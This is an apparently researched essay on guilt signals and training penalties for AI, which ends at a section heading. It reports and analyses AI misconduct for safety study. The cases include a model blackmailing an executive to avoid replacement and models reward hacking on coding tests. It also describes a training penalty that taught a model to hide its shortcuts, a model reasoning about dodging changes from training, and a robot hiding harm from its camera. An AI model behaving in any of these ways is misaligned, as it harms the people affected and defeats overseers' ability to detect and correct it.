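In one of the paper's tests, the model worked as an email assistant and learned that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It normally blackmailed him in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers slightly strengthened the "desperate" vector, and fell to zero when they strengthened "calm" by the same amount. They used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised that it was being tested.

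They found a similar effect on programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. Moving the "desperate" vector from strongly suppressed to strongly boosted raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The boosted model could cheat without any visible sign of desperation in what it wrote. An emotion representation can therefore affect a model's behaviour without showing in its text, just as Mistral could express regret and then defect.

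The effect of strengthening "guilty" is hard to predict from these results, because whether an emotion is pleasant doesn't simply determine its effect on blackmail. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. A little extra anger increased it, but a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. Nervousness is not the same as guilt, but this might suggest that some unease about one's own conduct is useful.

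Strengthening a desirable emotion can have side effects too. Strengthening "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Strengthening "loving" led it to encourage a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Too much guilt could plausibly have similar side effects, such as making a model apologise for correct answers as soon as a user objects.

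Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and do not conclude that the model feels anything. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that changing the vectors shows the model uses them, but considers this a weak sense of use. In people, an emotion also coordinates attention, memory and readiness to act, and successive emotions form a history. Zare argues that a system without such a history could have emotional episodes but no lasting character. This matters particularly for guilt, which is about something the same agent did earlier.

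A more direct test of guilt would combine these methods. Researchers could run the power-grid game on a model whose internal activity they can measure, without mentioning guilt in the prompt, and check whether the "guilty" vector becomes more active after an agent taps the grid. They could then suppress the vector and count the agent's apologies and later taps. If the agent apologised as often as before but returned to the grid sooner, the vector would be affecting its use of the grid more than its apologies.

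## A training penalty that taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts

A developer who catches a language model misbehaving during training can correct it without finding a feeling inside it, usually by applying a training penalty. The developer gives the output a lower reward, and the training software adjusts the model so that similar outputs become less likely. This is probably the closest thing to punishment that regularly happens to language models. How well it works depends on what is penalized, and in one training run at Google the penalty was applied to the wrong thing.

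### How a penalty changes a model

*Steering RL Training* describes a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that earned reward for solving programming problems but could also earn it by overwriting the function that tested its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. In every run, the model learned the shortcut within about 100 training steps without being told to, and then used it 79% of the time. One remedy in the study is a monitor that flags such answers so the training software can lower their reward.

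Suppose a model takes a shortcut with probability p, and let z stand for its inclination to do so, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the simplest kind of training, each step changes z on average by

Δz = η p(1 − p)(R_s − R_h)

Here R_s is the average reward for the shortcut, R_h is the average reward for an honest attempt, and η is the step size. If the shortcut always passes the test and earns 1, while honest attempts pass 30% of the time and earn 0.3 on average, the last bracket is 0.7 and shortcuts become more common. A penalty of 1 on the shortcut changes the bracket to −0.3, and shortcuts become rarer. But p(1 − p) is almost zero when the model rarely takes the shortcut in training, so the penalty then has little direct effect.

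The penalty can work even if the model has no information about it. The model writes an answer, a separate program scores it, and the software changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The score isn't in the model's input unless somebody puts it there, and the model has no memory of the process afterwards. This is more like breeding than threatening, since a breeder who keeps only the quiet dogs will get quieter dogs without any dog learning to fear the breeder.

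In *Misaligned!*, the blogger thezvi quotes a finding about the model GLM-5.3 from Apollo Research, which tests AI models. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, without prompting, that a bad action during training could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. Apollo detected this reasoning in only one or two runs per thousand, but is worried by it because a model that understands how training will change it could behave well just to avoid being changed.

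### What Google's percentages measure

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this a boon for safety researchers, who can check the reasoning for signs of trouble. A model about to cheat on a programming test often writes that it will.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, gives the detailed figures, and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google sells, so these figures do not describe Argon itself.

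During training, the model used terms related to hacking 61% less often, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The proportion of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the drop in hacking-related terms might have thought the penalty was working.

The 61% fall is in vocabulary, and the number of shortcuts the model openly acknowledged probably fell much less. Suppose shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the suspicious features. Every 100 shortcuts at the start would then become 126 at the end. Silent ones would rise from about 11 to about 46, while the ones the model mentioned would fall only from about 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because the features measure shortcuts indirectly. It suggests that the model mostly added silent shortcuts while keeping the open ones, and wrote less about the open ones.

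This could happen with the rewards in the earlier example if the penalty of 1 applied only when the written reasoning mentioned the shortcut.

| What the model does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 on average | 0.3 on average |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, training rewards shortcuts equally whether or not the model mentions them. With the penalty, shortcuts the model doesn't mention score highest. If the model sometimes leaves out the mention by chance, training makes the omission more common, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

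Google's comparison fits this explanation. In a similar run after the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though it comes from only one pair of runs. It is weaker evidence about the shortcuts themselves, which the ordinary reward may have encouraged anyway. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much each training pressure makes a trait more common, which would be useful in a case like this.

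*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) similarly reports that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by learning to cheat more cleverly. It presents lectures by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback.

### What developers can do instead of penalising the reasoning

*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's statement that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Google instead uses what the monitors find to repair the training tasks, so that a shortcut no longer earns reward. This is closer to Arkin's robot losing its bombs than to a penalty, because it removes the opportunity and does not depend on the model learning anything.

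A model's written reasoning may not stay informative even if developers keep it out of the reward. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

Cheating itself can become rare. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers a December 2026 benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while several other companies' models had rates above 10%. The results don't show which training methods made the difference, so the low rates can't be credited to penalties.

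### Judged as a punishment

The penalty in Google's run wasn't really a deterrent, because it could work without the model expecting anything. Judged as a deterrent, it would fail, since the signs of hacking increased. GLM-5.3 comes closer to the conditions for deterrence because it occasionally reasons about its own training, but a model that foresees the penalty may also foresee that it applies only to what the monitor notices.

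The training run moved the model towards hiding its shortcuts, which is not what a moral educator would want. In Haidt's account, guilt leads people to confess and shame leads them to hide, but the change in the model didn't require either emotion. A low score doesn't include the reason for it, so the model could learn to distinguish a dishonest answer from a wrong sum only from the pattern of scores over many examples.

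The score also conveyed no condemnation. Google could condemn the shortcuts in its report, and readers would understand, but the model would still learn only from the score. And the usual definition of punishment requires that someone intend the burden, whereas this penalty reached the reasoning by accident.

### Training that includes the reasons

If the problem with a penalty is that it comes without a reason, a developer could try training a model on reasons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), mainly with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model on fictional dilemmas where it could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Before the extra training, it took the harmful option 22% of the time.

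| Extra training examples | Amount of text, in tokens (word fragments) | Harmful choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An AI avoids the harmful option in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises users about *their* ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

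Training on examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect, even though every example showed a situation much like the test. Adding the reasoning made a large difference. Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment of its conduct.

The quality of the advice mattered more than its format. Claude produced the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the model made harmful choices 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training.

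These experiments do not directly compare reasons with penalties. Most of them trained the model to imitate examples, and compared examples that had more reasoning with examples that had less. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same dilemmas with rewards. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward when the training tasks encourage hacking, which was the problem in Google's run.

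Another of their methods, almost the opposite of giving a machine guilt, was to train models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories showed good "mental health", such as an AI managing its self-criticism and staying calm in hard conversations. The researchers don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

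The models did more than learn to repeat the reasons, since those that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But they did not seem fully persuaded, just as a person would not if they could explain what a good employee believes but answered differently when asked for their own view. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and even the later Claude Opus 4.5 did this.

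### How far a lesson spreads

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues reported the same problem with direct training on the test dilemmas. That training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on the advice data from *Teaching Claude Why* can be read as one method that generalized further than usual.

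Bad lessons also vary in how widely they generalize. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general, recommending theft as a way to make money. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated on graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that its answer would be graded.

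That second result also suggests a problem with penalties, since a model that can learn to cheat only where it expects a grade could presumably learn to be honest only there too.

### Paying a model to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding models for admitting their shortcuts, which Google's training run accidentally penalised. After finishing a task, the model writes a separate confession, which the developers reward only for its honesty. Willison (2026) quotes four of the OpenAI researchers, who compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. A model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and receives another for admitting it.

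Letting a model keep its reward after it confesses is generous to cheats, but it gives the model a reason to confess. Suppose cheating earns 1 and an honest confession earns another 1. A model that cheats gets 2 if it admits this and 1 if it denies it. If it lost the original reward by confessing, it would get 1 either way and have no reason to do so. If it were also penalized 1, it would get 0 for admitting and 1 for denying. It would then do better to deny cheating, which is the problem Google had.

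The drawback is that training would still favour the shortcut. In this example, an honest attempt followed by an honest report earns 1.3 on average, well below the 2 earned by cheating and then confessing. The confession makes the shortcut visible, and people then have to fix the task.

The judge of the confession also has to be harder to fool than the judge of the task. The OpenAI researchers argue that it will be, but offer this as a hypothesis. If the confession's judge can't detect a shortcut, a false denial looks honest and earns the full reward.

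### Could a low reward hurt?

If Robert Sparrow is right that punishment requires suffering, these penalties are punishment only if the model can suffer from them. The main argument that it might is that negative reward works partly like pain, which teaches animals to avoid whatever hurt them. Some of the brain's dopamine cells also signal something much like the prediction error in reinforcement learning. Anyone who thinks feelings are defined by their function should take these similarities seriously, and training involves so many low scores that even a small chance of pain would matter.

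Learning to avoid something is only part of what pain does, and a prediction error can be negative without any pain, as when a good meal is slightly worse than expected. The sign of the reward is also arbitrary. If negative reward were pain, a developer could abolish it by adding 10 to every score, which would leave the model's behaviour the same.

A defender could reply that scoring below average hurts, and that adding 10 to every score doesn't change which answers fall below it. That is more plausible, but some answers nearly always score below average, so nearly all reward-based training would be painful, including training in arithmetic as well as penalties for wrongdoing.

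Timing is a bigger difficulty. In the simple method described above, the score only multiplies the change to the weights. The model processes the same text in the same way whether the score is 1 or −1, and the score affects only its later behavior. So if any feeling depends on what happens inside the model while it processes text, the model can't feel the penalty when it arrives. Someone could argue that the change to the weights is felt, but it is hard to say what would feel it.

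The better evidence for some kind of inner life comes from what happens while a model works, such as the "desperate" pattern that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude. If anything in training is unpleasant for a model, an impossible task may be more likely to be unpleasant than the low score that follows it. But those researchers did not conclude that Claude feels anything, and Zare's objection about the lack of a lasting history applies here too.

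A model could also be worse off without feeling pain, if it wanted reward and failed to get it. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test of whether a model wants reward. They used invented documents to teach a model what its grader prefers and what another authority prefers, such as users or the law, then checked which one it tried to please at different stages of training. They reported that training affected the model's choice, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model. Training a model with reward therefore doesn't always make it want reward, and a model that chose to please its grader might still not mind failing.

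On present evidence, a training penalty seems unlikely to hurt the way a punishment hurts a person, but nobody has a test that could settle it. In *AI #197*, thezvi discusses a Center for AI Safety proposal to "neutralize" AI systems so that nobody would have grounds to say they deserve rights. If this worked, people could penalise and switch off machines without wronging them. thezvi replies that neutralizing models would damage their abilities and alignment and set them against people, and that anyone who doesn't want machines with a claim to rights should consider not building them.

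In Google's run, a penalty on mentioning shortcuts made the mentions rarer, but the model kept taking the shortcuts. A penalty on talk of distress could likewise reduce the talk without changing whatever lies behind it, if anything does. Developers who want to use a model's reports about itself as evidence would have to avoid rewarding or penalizing those reports in training.

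## How a guilt signal can reward the harm it is meant to prevent

A badly designed guilt signal can make harm more attractive to a machine than it would be with no signal at all. In the training run Google described in its work on Gemini 4 Argon, a misplaced penalty made a model less likely to mention its shortcuts, and a machine could learn to hide other kinds of harm in the same way. It could also cause harm in order to be rewarded for making amends, or seek out harm because a sign error turned the penalty into a reward.

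A limited search found no documented case of a guilt signal that increased harm. The evidence is mostly objections, arithmetic and accidents with ordinary rewards, plus one experiment in which two researchers made a robot work against the player it had been helping.

### How many atrocities does a robot need?

In the IEET essay, Kevin LaGrandeur objects that Arkin's guilt software would activate only after the robot had committed an atrocity. He accepts that guilt works this way in people too, and that Arkin expected the machine to avoid similar situations afterwards. But few battlefield situations are identical, so he asks how many different atrocities one robot would have to commit before it had enough examples to learn from.

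A very simple learning agent might have to cause one death in each situation before guilt changes what it does there. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a short cut through a crowd and 5 for the long way. One trip in 100 through the crowd kills somebody, and guilt then takes away 1,000 points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot's estimate for the short cut climbs to about 10 and stays there until the first death, when it drops to −90 and the robot changes route. If the robot keeps a separate estimate for each street, that death doesn't change its estimate for the next street, so it keeps taking the short cut there until somebody dies.

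A neural network can apply what it learns on one street to another, so it may need fewer deaths to learn from, but it can also forget what it learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that use a network to estimate future reward and train it on their recent experience. Once such an agent stops having accidents, the old ones eventually drop out of its training data, and the agent can drift back to the behaviour that caused them. The paper compares this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember not to. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the accident.

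Their remedy is a second network that predicts how likely a catastrophe is within the next few steps. The agent loses reward in proportion to this prediction, so if the full penalty is 10 and the predicted chance is 30%, it loses 3. The software permanently stores the situations that led up to each catastrophe so that the second network doesn't forget them. In the video game Asteroids, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe, agents with this penalty scored higher and lost fewer lives. The penalty works like anticipated guilt because it applies before the harm happens. But the second network still needs some catastrophes to learn from.

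A person can prevent even those harms by watching the agent and blocking dangerous actions. *Trial without Error* (2017) tested this on video games. When the researchers stopped blocking catastrophes and penalised them instead, the agent mostly avoided them, but the rate never fell to zero. In Pong, even an agent whose dangerous actions were still being blocked attempted about one per hundred episodes. This suggests the block should stay in place permanently, whatever the agent has learned.

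Blocking also partly answers LaGrandeur, because a robot could lose reward for atrocities that it only tried to commit. Alternatively, it could make its mistakes in a simulator. Nobody would die in either case, but his point about unfamiliar situations would remain, because somebody would have to recognise the dangerous action in time to block it, or think to simulate it beforehand.

### When making amends pays

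A guilt signal can reward harm if it also rewards repair, because an agent could cause harm in order to earn the reward for repairing it. Making amends calmed the three-year-olds in Vaish's study, and a designer might imitate this by rewarding an agent for repair. LaGrandeur raises a different objection, that guilt needs harm to work.

Suppose a harmful act brings the agent a benefit b and a guilt penalty g. One step later, the agent can repair the harm at a cost c and receive relief r. With a discount factor γ, harm followed by repair pays when

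b − g + γ(r − c) > 0

The table shows what happens if γ is 0.9, guilt is 10 and repair costs 1.

| Relief for repairing the harm | Benefit above which harm pays |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 3 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 1.9 |
| 13 | −0.8 |

With no relief, the agent would skip the repair, so only the guilt of 10 deters it from doing harm. With relief of 13, the agent gains 0.8 by hurting somebody and helping them afterwards, even if it gets nothing else out of the harm, and it can then do the same again. The agent makes such a gain whenever relief exceeds g/γ + c, about 12.1 here.

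A company could arrive at these numbers by accident. One team gives the delivery robot a penalty of 10 for knocking somebody over, and another team later adds a reward of 13 for giving first aid. Each number looks sensible separately, but together they give the robot a net reward of 3 for knocking somebody over and then giving first aid.

Relief of 10 cuts the deterrent from 10 to 1.9. This problem is easier to overlook, because it seems fair to cancel exactly as much guilt as the harm caused. A deterrent of 1.9 may be reasonable if the robot breaks a vase and replaces it so promptly that nobody is worse off. It is much too low if the repair is only a gesture, or if the harm is a death, which no repair can make up for.

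The closest observed behaviour is in Mohammadi and Yavari's survival game, where a Gemini agent planned to tap the hospitals' grid and then relieve its guilt by giving power away. Nobody was training the agent with a reward for relief, so the example shows only that a language model can produce such a plan.

Engineers have seen the same kind of loop in ordinary learning agents. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes an account of a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in the 1990s. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, an agent gains 2 points for each step forward and loses 1 point for each step back. If it goes back and forth for long enough, it earns more than the 100 points it would get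 for reaching the goal.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a robot footballer whose rewards for getting the ball can add up to more than its reward for scoring. Harm and repair would form the same sort of loop if the agent earned more for repairing harm than it lost for causing it.

The formula also suggests a safe range for relief. Relief must be greater than c, or the agent will not make the repair, but less than c + (g − b)/γ, or harm will bring a net reward. If the agent can gain at most 5 from a harm, relief should be between 1 and about 6.6. If it could gain more than 10, no amount of relief would be safe, because harm would bring a net reward even without relief.

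Another option is to drop the reward for repair and subtract guilt at every step until the agent makes amends. If guilt takes away 1 point per step, an agent that never repairs a harm loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 points in total. Repairing the harm at the next step reduces the loss to 1.9, including the points lost by making the repair. The agent therefore has a good reason to help and can't gain by harming people first. However, it still loses little by doing harm whenever repair is quick and easy.

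### A guilt term that cancels itself out

There is a standard way to prevent loops like the bicycle's. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential could rise as the bicycle gets closer to the goal. The agent would then lose as much reward by riding away as it gains by riding back, so it would gain nothing by circling. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term never changes which behaviour is best. They also proved that no other kind of extra reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the task.

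An engineer might therefore try to build guilt from a potential that is 0 when the agent has nothing to make up for and −11.1 when it has done an unrepaired harm. With γ at 0.9, the agent loses 10 when it does the harm. If it repairs the harm one step later, it gains 11.1, which is worth 10 at the time of the harm. The guilt and relief cancel, so the agent can no longer gain from repeating the cycle.

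This also removes the deterrent. An agent that repairs the harm loses only the reward it gives up to make the repair, which is worth 0.9 after discounting, and it can avoid even that loss by staying guilty. The formula then gives it a reward of 0.9 × (−11.1) + 11.1, or about 1.1, at every step. Over an unlimited future, these rewards are also worth 10 at the time of the harm. The agent gets its guilt penalty back whether or not it makes amends, so its best plan is to do any harm that benefits it and never repair the damage.

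If the extra reward cannot change the best behaviour, as the theorem shows, an agent that would have done harm without guilt will still do it with guilt once it has learned the task fully. Ng and colleagues wanted to guide an agent during training without changing its goal, but somebody who adds guilt usually wants to change what the agent ends up doing.

Some deterrence can survive if the task ends after a fixed number of steps. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that over N steps, all the extra rewards in between cancel, and the agent's total changes by only

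γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent starts with nothing to make up for, so Φ(s₀) is 0, and guilt changes its total reward only if it is still guilty at the end. Suppose the task lasts ten steps and the agent does harm in the first. If it never repairs the harm, it loses about 3.9 points. If it waits until the last step to make amends, it loses only the points deducted for the repair, about 0.39 after discounting. Its best plan would therefore be to leave the victim without help until the last step.

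Even this remaining penalty disappears if the designer follows Grześ's advice to set the potential to zero wherever a task ends. He recommends this because leftover potential can change the agent's goal. In one of his examples, it makes an agent prefer a final state worth 0 to one worth 100. That is a bug in most tasks, but a guilt penalty can deter harm only if some of it remains when the task ends. Its designer must therefore give up the guarantee and check for profitable loops some other way.

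### Guilt that depends on being caught

All these calculations assume that the guilt signal rises whenever the agent does harm. A real machine would rely on a camera, a witness or a log to detect harm, and an agent that loses reward only for recorded harm has a reason to interfere with the record.

Suppose causing a harm adds 4 to a robot's reward, guilt subtracts 10, and the robot's camera has a 90% chance of recording what happened. The robot can turn the camera away, which subtracts 1 from its reward and reduces that chance to 20%.

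| What the robot does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Avoids the harm | 0 |
| Does harm with the camera on | 4 − 9 = −5 |
| Does harm with the camera turned away | 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 |

The guilt signal deters the robot from doing harm openly but not from doing it out of sight. Without the signal, the robot would do the harm and leave the camera on, so people would at least know about it.

Doubling the guilt penalty to 20 would also remove the incentive for the hidden harm, by lowering its expected reward to −1. But it would give the robot a stronger reason to hide accidents. If the robot can turn the camera away after an accident but before the camera records the victim, doing so raises its expected reward by 6 points when the penalty is 10 and by 13 when it is 20. The victim of a hidden accident would be less likely to get help.

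A robot could also avoid guilt by overstating the harm it predicts, even if it reported the actual damage accurately. Arkin's adaptor adds guilt when the observed damage exceeds the damage the robot predicted. Suppose the governor would allow up to five civilian deaths in a strike, the robot's honest prediction is one, and three people die. The robot would accrue guilt if it had predicted one death, but not if it had predicted five. Arkin's design limits this overstatement, because the governor would block the strike if the robot predicted more than five deaths. If a robot learned to make its own predictions and earned reward for keeping its weapons, it might learn to predict just under the governor's limit every time.

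Arkin and colleagues' separate work on robot deception helps show when a machine might have a reason to mislead its supervisors. In their example, a robot hides from an enemy in one of three corridors and leaves muddy tracks leading to another. Their algorithm recommends deception when the robot's results depend heavily on the other party's actions and their interests conflict. A robot that lost reward whenever an inspector reported casualties would be in that position with the inspector. The guilt prototype doesn't include this algorithm, but a learning agent might find a similar strategy by trial and error.

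The obvious precaution is to measure harm with something the agent can't influence. Arkin's adaptor partly does this by using reports from commanders on the ground. A designer could also treat missing evidence as a wrong. Deducting 3 points whenever the camera points away would reduce the expected reward for hidden harm in the table from 1 to −2. But the robot would also lose points when its camera broke, and it might refuse to work where its view was poor.

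### A helper that turns against the player

A machine can pursue harm if its guilt signal has the wrong sign, even when the designer has set all the amounts correctly. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this with two humanoid robots in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They imagined a robot called Walter, which can see which cup hides the ball, helping a person play a shell game against a swindler. In the laboratory, one robot played the person and the other played Walter. Two marked positions on the floor stood in for the cups, and only Walter knew which was correct.

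About once a second, Walter worked out which position the player was heading for. It then predicted the result of five possible actions: doing nothing, walking to either position, or pointing to either one. It rated each result for the player with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres between the player's predicted final position and the *wrong* choice. The value of q is about 0.08 if the player ends up on the wrong spot and almost 1 if the player ends up a metre away. Walter chose the action with the highest rating if the best and worst ratings differed by more than 0.2.

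The helpful version worked as intended. When the player headed for the wrong position, Walter waved its arms and pointed to the right one. Otherwise, it didn't interfere. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that determined whose result counted and whether it counted positively or negatively.

| Version | Value that Walter maximised | What Walter did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The player's result | Corrected the player's mistakes |
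| Competitive | Its own result | Went to the correct position itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the player's result | Pointed a player who was about to win to the wrong position |

The aggressive version gained nothing by this. It also left the player alone when the player was already heading for the wrong position. The helpful version could already do everything needed to cause a loss, including predicting where the player would go and what advice would change that.

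The experiment was partly artificial because the player always followed Walter's advice. A person who lost twice would probably stop listening. Walter also had no guilt signal. It evaluated actions before taking them and learned nothing from the results, so it was more like Arkin's governor than his adaptor. But the same mistake is easy to make with guilt. If a programmer adds the guilt term to a learning agent's reward instead of subtracting it, each harm increases the reward by 10 and relief reduces it.

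*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a paper from OpenAI, describes a similar failure in a language model, in which a bug flipped the sign of the reward during training. On its own, a flipped reward would usually have produced gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of a second term that kept the model's writing close to natural language. As a result, the model learned to write fluent text with the worst possible rating, which the paper calls "maximally bad output".

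Bad training data can also reverse a reward without any change to the code. Developers often score a language model's answers with a reward model, a second model that learns from examples of better and worse answers. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, each with the harmful answer marked as better. It then preferred harmful advice in 86% of test pairs from seven other fields, such as law and home safety, up from 0% before the training. Its overall score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about 5 points, so a developer who relied on that score could easily miss the change.

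The reversal wasn't complete. On broad, open-ended questions, the same reward model preferred the harmful answer only 17% of the time. A guilt signal that relied on a learned judgment of harm could still have the same problem. If it rated harmful advice as good, it could penalise a model for helping.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that preventing such misuse requires laws as well as engineering. They mention a safeguard in which a robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and stops working if the check fails, but they doubt it would deter a determined hacker.

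By 2018, Winfield had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into machines such as driverless cars, though two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he warns that manufacturers could insert unethical behaviour to exploit customers, users or technicians could choose dangerous settings, and hackers could change the rules of a whole fleet of cars.

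Winfield's argument is strongest for robots like Walter, which predict in detail what is good and bad for a person. An ordinary car is vulnerable to hackers too, but he thinks it would be much harder to turn into a weapon because it has no small set of ethical rules to reverse. A simple counter that goes up after a collision would be much less useful to an attacker.

### What would change if Arkin's robot learned

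Most of these problems don't apply to Arkin's prototype. The governor doesn't use the guilt score to choose a weapon and firing position, so the robot has no incentive to lower its score. The robot also can't be rewarded by relief from guilt during a mission, because its score never falls. The governor can veto a forbidden strike no matter how low the score is.

Reversing the sign would also do less damage when guilt limits a robot's actions than when it is part of a reward. If a programming error made the guilt score fall after each bad strike, the robot would never reach the threshold at which it loses its bombs. It would be as dangerous as a robot without the adaptor, but it would not start looking for civilians to kill. To make it do that, an attacker would have to change the targeting software and get past the governor.

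Arkin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could one day set some of the adaptor's numbers. If an engineer rewarded the robot for destroying targets and let it adjust those numbers, the simplest way to increase its reward would be to set the weights for civilian deaths close to zero. The learning process would therefore need a separate measure of harm that the robot couldn't adjust.

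Letting the robot learn its tactics or its damage estimates would create other incentives. Losing weapons would reduce its future reward, giving it an incentive to avoid unexpected damage, as the designers want. But it would also have an incentive to overestimate damage in its predictions or to avoid looking closely at what it had hit. The governor would still block strikes that broke its rules, as far as the robot's information allowed, but it would rely on predictions that the robot had an incentive to distort.

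The deterrent would also weaken as the mission went on. Suppose the robot has ten targets and earns 1 point for each one it destroys. It could miss out on 9 points if it lost all its weapons after the first strike, but none if it lost them after the last. If a review then restored its weapons before the next mission, the robot would get its relief without giving up any points. Carrying the guilt score over between missions would reduce this problem, though the robot would still have no points to lose after the last strike of its final mission.

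## Whether a robot that bombs surrendering soldiers can be punished

Engineers use a guilt signal to change what a robot does next, but people also punish others for what they have already done. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an autonomous aircraft does it.

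WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, who fears that autonomous weapons will not be able to tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. That would be a mistake, whereas Sparrow's aircraft recognises the surrender and attacks anyway.

### Who could answer for the deaths

Sparrow's argument has five steps:

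1. An army fights justly only if people can fairly hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody could punish it.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for these deaths, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

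The philosopher Andreas Matthias called cases like this responsibility gaps, in which an autonomous machine does harm and no person or machine seems to deserve blame for it.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the enemy. He argues that if nobody has to answer for killing them, we treat them like vermin. He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically do so, and he criticizes anti-personnel mines for the same reason.

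Programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, and the army used it anyway, Sparrow thinks the responsibility passes to the army. If the aircraft also learns from experience, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies would prefer to treat autonomous weapons like artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible even for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this approach for the weapons that existed in 2007. But the more a weapon chooses where to strike, which a shell cannot do, the less fair it seems to blame the officer for its choice.

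### Suffering that moves us

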